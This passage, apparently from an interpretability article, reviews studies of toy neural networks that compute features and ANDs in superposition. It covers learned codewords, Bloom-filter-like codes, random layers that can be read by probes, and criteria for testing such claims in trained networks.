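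The weights show how the network does this. Each input connects to between five and seven neurons with a weight of about 0.34, and to the rest with a weight of about −0.02. The strongly connected neurons form the input's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The pseudoinverse of the input weights is the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. The output weights are close to a scaled copy of it, so each output depends mainly on the neurons in its own feature's codeword.

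Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codewords identify the features by taking the activation values that one feature produced and placing them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was then the largest. Which neurons are active, rather than their exact activation values, therefore determines which output is largest.

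Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword, its weight to all other neurons, and the scale of the output weights. A network rebuilt from these numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for the network that computes 50 features exactly. Hand-designed codewords of five neurons did as well as the learned ones if their overlaps were small and every neuron was in the same number of codewords. Random codewords that weren't adjusted to reduce overlaps gave 1.9 times the trained network's loss.

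The remaining difference comes from details that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. Neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the larger weights. But when they fitted the weights of a designed code in which every neuron was in the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much.

The outputs are also too small. When one input is active and positive, its output is about 0.81 of the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, since smaller outputs also mean less leakage into the outputs of inactive features. With an average response of 0.81, T is 81, and the formula above gives a total squared error of at least 69, which is 38 percent more than the error of 50 from ignoring half of the features. Most of that error is leakage, which is about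 0.08 in a typical inactive output. The fourth-power loss includes this leakage, but the comparison of errors across features doesn't, because it uses only inputs on which the feature is positive.

So this network has much lower fourth-power error than the baseline but higher squared error, at least when one input is active. If computation in superposition means having a lower loss than any network without sharing, then whether this network qualifies depends on which loss we use. Fourth-power error seems the better choice if the next layer applies thresholds, since a threshold removes small leaks but cannot restore an ignored feature. The leaks matter more if the next layer adds up many outputs.

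The main network has one layer and clean inputs. Two further checks used inputs in superposition. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the spread of error rose to 0.20, and with 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons it was 0.06. Both values are far below 1, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether these networks used the same mechanism as the main one.

Gibson found similar codewords in a different task at about the same time. In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (2026), a small network receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens and has to give those tokens equal probability and all others zero. The vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the vector, so the inputs are in superposition. The learned weights assign each token a random-looking set of positions, much as a Bloom filter does. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records a set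 by marking several positions for each member. It accepts an item as a member if all of the item's positions are marked, so it never misses a member but occasionally accepts a non-member whose positions are all marked by chance.

The network made the same kind of error. On rare inputs it gave an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones, and all of the extra token's positions also belonged to correct tokens. The hidden layer appears to reduce positions shared by several tokens to about the level of the others, so each position counts only as marked or unmarked. This explains why false positives are rare, but not why the probabilities of the correct tokens are so nearly equal, and Gibson calls the account incomplete.

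### A learned solution to universal AND

Unlike these two tasks, universal AND combines features, and in *Compressed Computation* Newgas trained networks on it with clean inputs. The main network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 ANDs. Newgas trained a second set of weights at the same time to read each AND from the neurons. Because most pairs have no active member, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active members counted equally as groups.

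In the designed circuit, each neuron receives a small random subset of the inputs. In the trained network, every neuron receives every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The table shows their outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

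| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | Only first weight 0.1 | Only second weight 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To read the AND, the network adds the first and last columns, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. This gives 1 in the last row and 0 in the others. The same combination of four averages improves the readout of the designed circuit. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over all the neurons in each group.

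Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is of order k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d (log m)²) for the sparse design, so the dense circuit is more accurate if k is small compared with √d/(log m)². The estimate uses several approximations and assumes that the sparse design has only the simpler readout, so part of the dense circuit's advantage may come from the readout. Training also penalized large weights, which favors spreading each computation over many neurons.

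The networks used the same dense pattern even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own, so shared neurons are not evidence that a network was short of neurons. When ten or more inputs were active, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs, training often found a much less interesting solution. Some networks returned 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which is the best multiple of the sum when the three cases are weighted equally, but does not compute an AND. A network can therefore have a loss somewhat better than chance without computing any ANDs.

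Trained networks may also combine mechanisms. *Computation in Superposition* reports that a network that learned to recognize valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the mechanism of a handcrafted network for the same task.

### Learned routes to shared neurons

Adler and colleagues found a pattern closer to the designed circuits, in which both inputs of an AND connect to the same small set of neurons. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to compute the OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The raw weights looked disordered, but after they put paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights, the two columns of weights in each pair were nearly identical. For example, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to the same six neurons.

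The neurons with negative output weights respond when one member of a pair is active without the other, which is evidence against the AND. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs but share two neurons, so together they produce some false evidence that an AND is true. A neuron with a negative output weight cancels this false evidence. Inputs 3 and 11 have weights of opposite sign to that neuron, so it stays mostly inactive when both are active.

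This structure is clear enough to reveal the formula. For each input, Adler and colleagues found the other input whose weights, ignoring signs, correlated most with its own. When the network was trained on enough data to generalize well, this method nearly always recovered every pair.

However, eight ANDs on 16 neurons do not meet any definition that requires fewer neurons than functions. The network could have given each AND its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training was more likely to find an overlapping code because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones. In larger experiments, they trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas that combine up to 64 ANDs of four inputs. The routing pattern is well supported as a way of sharing neurons, but in these experiments errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the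 number of neurons, which is where computational superposition would begin. The network also only has to output whether any AND is true, which is easier than making each one readable.

### Reading ANDs from a network that learned nothing

ANDs can be readable even in an untrained network. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random normal weights and no biases, the AND of any two inputs can be read from a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Their readout uses only the signs of the weights. It adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others.

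Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average output of each group of neurons when no inputs outside the pair are active.

| Active inputs | Weights with the same sign | Weights with opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If only the first input is active, the sign of the second input's weight has no effect on the output, so both groups have the same average. If both inputs are active, weights with the same sign add up to either a large positive sum or a negative one, which the ReLU sets to zero. Weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the average output is lower. Dividing the difference between the two averages by 0.47 gives a reading of 1 for a true AND and 0 for a false one. Inputs outside the pair do not bias the readings of false ANDs, because their weights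 are unrelated to whether the pair's signs match. However, they reduce the difference for true ANDs, so the divisor has to suit the number of active inputs.

With 10,000 neurons and two active inputs, readings are typically off by about 0.04. The worst reading among the 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 inputs would be off by about 0.2 on a typical input, so a threshold at ½ would get them all right. The designed circuit of the same size is about as accurate.

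This random layer computes in superposition by the basic version of Hänni and colleagues' definition, because it has far fewer neurons than ANDs and each AND can be read linearly from them with a small error. But the layer has not learned anything, and no later layer uses the ANDs. Instead, the researcher chooses a readout for each pair after seeing the weights. Newgas found that the choice of weights matters less than expected in trained networks too. When the first layer was frozen at random values, training only the readout produced a similar pattern, and learning two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

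This is why a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses a feature. Hänni and colleagues extend the warning to directions that explain most of a feature's variance and to the features that sparse autoencoders find. They also suggest that random ANDs may explain a 2024 observation by Marks that linear probes can read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features in language models. An XOR is a weighted sum of the two features and their AND, so a linear probe can read it whenever linear probes can read those three. Newgas's readout weights for the dense circuit are about 2.4 times as large for an XOR as for a single input. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to find the single input when both fit the data.

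### What to test in a trained network

The misleading result with 50 neurons shows that the loss should depend only on the functions in question. The baseline should be the best network that does not share neurons between functions. The error should also be low for each function separately, since a low average can hide features that the network ignores. The leakage in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network is a reason to report errors on inactive outputs too.

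A random control is important because untrained weights can separate features almost as well as trained ones. Borobia and colleagues trained networks of width 400 on fourth-power error, and these kept every feature separable with about 10 features active, compared with about 8 for untrained random directions. Only the difference of about two can be credited to training, and it was slightly smaller than at width 200.

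Researchers can establish the mechanism by explaining the weights and then testing the explanation with interventions. Rebuilding a network from three numbers is a strong test because a wrong description would probably produce a much higher loss. The swap test adds evidence that the output layer responds to the codewords. Neither test would be easy in a language model, where nobody knows the full list of features or the correct output for each.

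The hardest thing to show is that later layers use the results. Most of these toy networks end at a readout that the researchers trained or designed for the purpose. Hänni and colleagues mention one piece of indirect evidence from a real model, which they call weak. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, hardly affected its output. A layer that corrects errors between steps of computation would have this effect, but so could other mechanisms.

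The table shows how the five main examples fare.

| Network | Clean target | Low error for each function | Intervention | Account of the weights | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs with mixing | No | Similar for all, but only about 70 percent of each response | Advantage vanishes on clean target | Partial | Not tested |
| 100 ReLUs, fourth-power error | Yes | Yes, apart from weak outputs and leakage | Swap test | Three numbers recover most of the performance | Not tested |
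| Learned universal AND | Yes | Depends on sparsity | First layer frozen at random values | Two weights, four groups of neurons | Trained readout only |
| Learned routing | Yes | One output, so not measured | None, weights only | Recovers the formula | Output neuron combines the ANDs |
| Random layer | No training | Yes, if wide enough | None | Signs of random weights | None |

The network trained on fourth-power error is the strongest evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. It shows only that one layer can share neurons among many simple functions, not that later layers in a deeper network would use the results.

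### Why counting dimensions is not enough

A network that computes more functions than it has dimensions isn't necessarily computing in superposition, because the same width is compatible with several mechanisms. In the earlier example of 20 active features out of a million, computing all pairwise ANDs directly takes about 3,200 dimensions, while a non-linear code needs only 40. By the formulas of Li and colleagues, a network that recovers the features first needs about 1,200, or about 550 if it solves an optimization problem for each input.

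A width of 4,000 would allow any of these, so we can't tell from the width which one a network uses, whether it combined the features before or after removing the interference, or whether it works at all. In one simulation, Li and colleagues kept the directions, width and inputs the same and changed only the bias of the threshold units. Every AND was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a bias that balanced the two kinds of error, but in only two with the bias at the midpoint.
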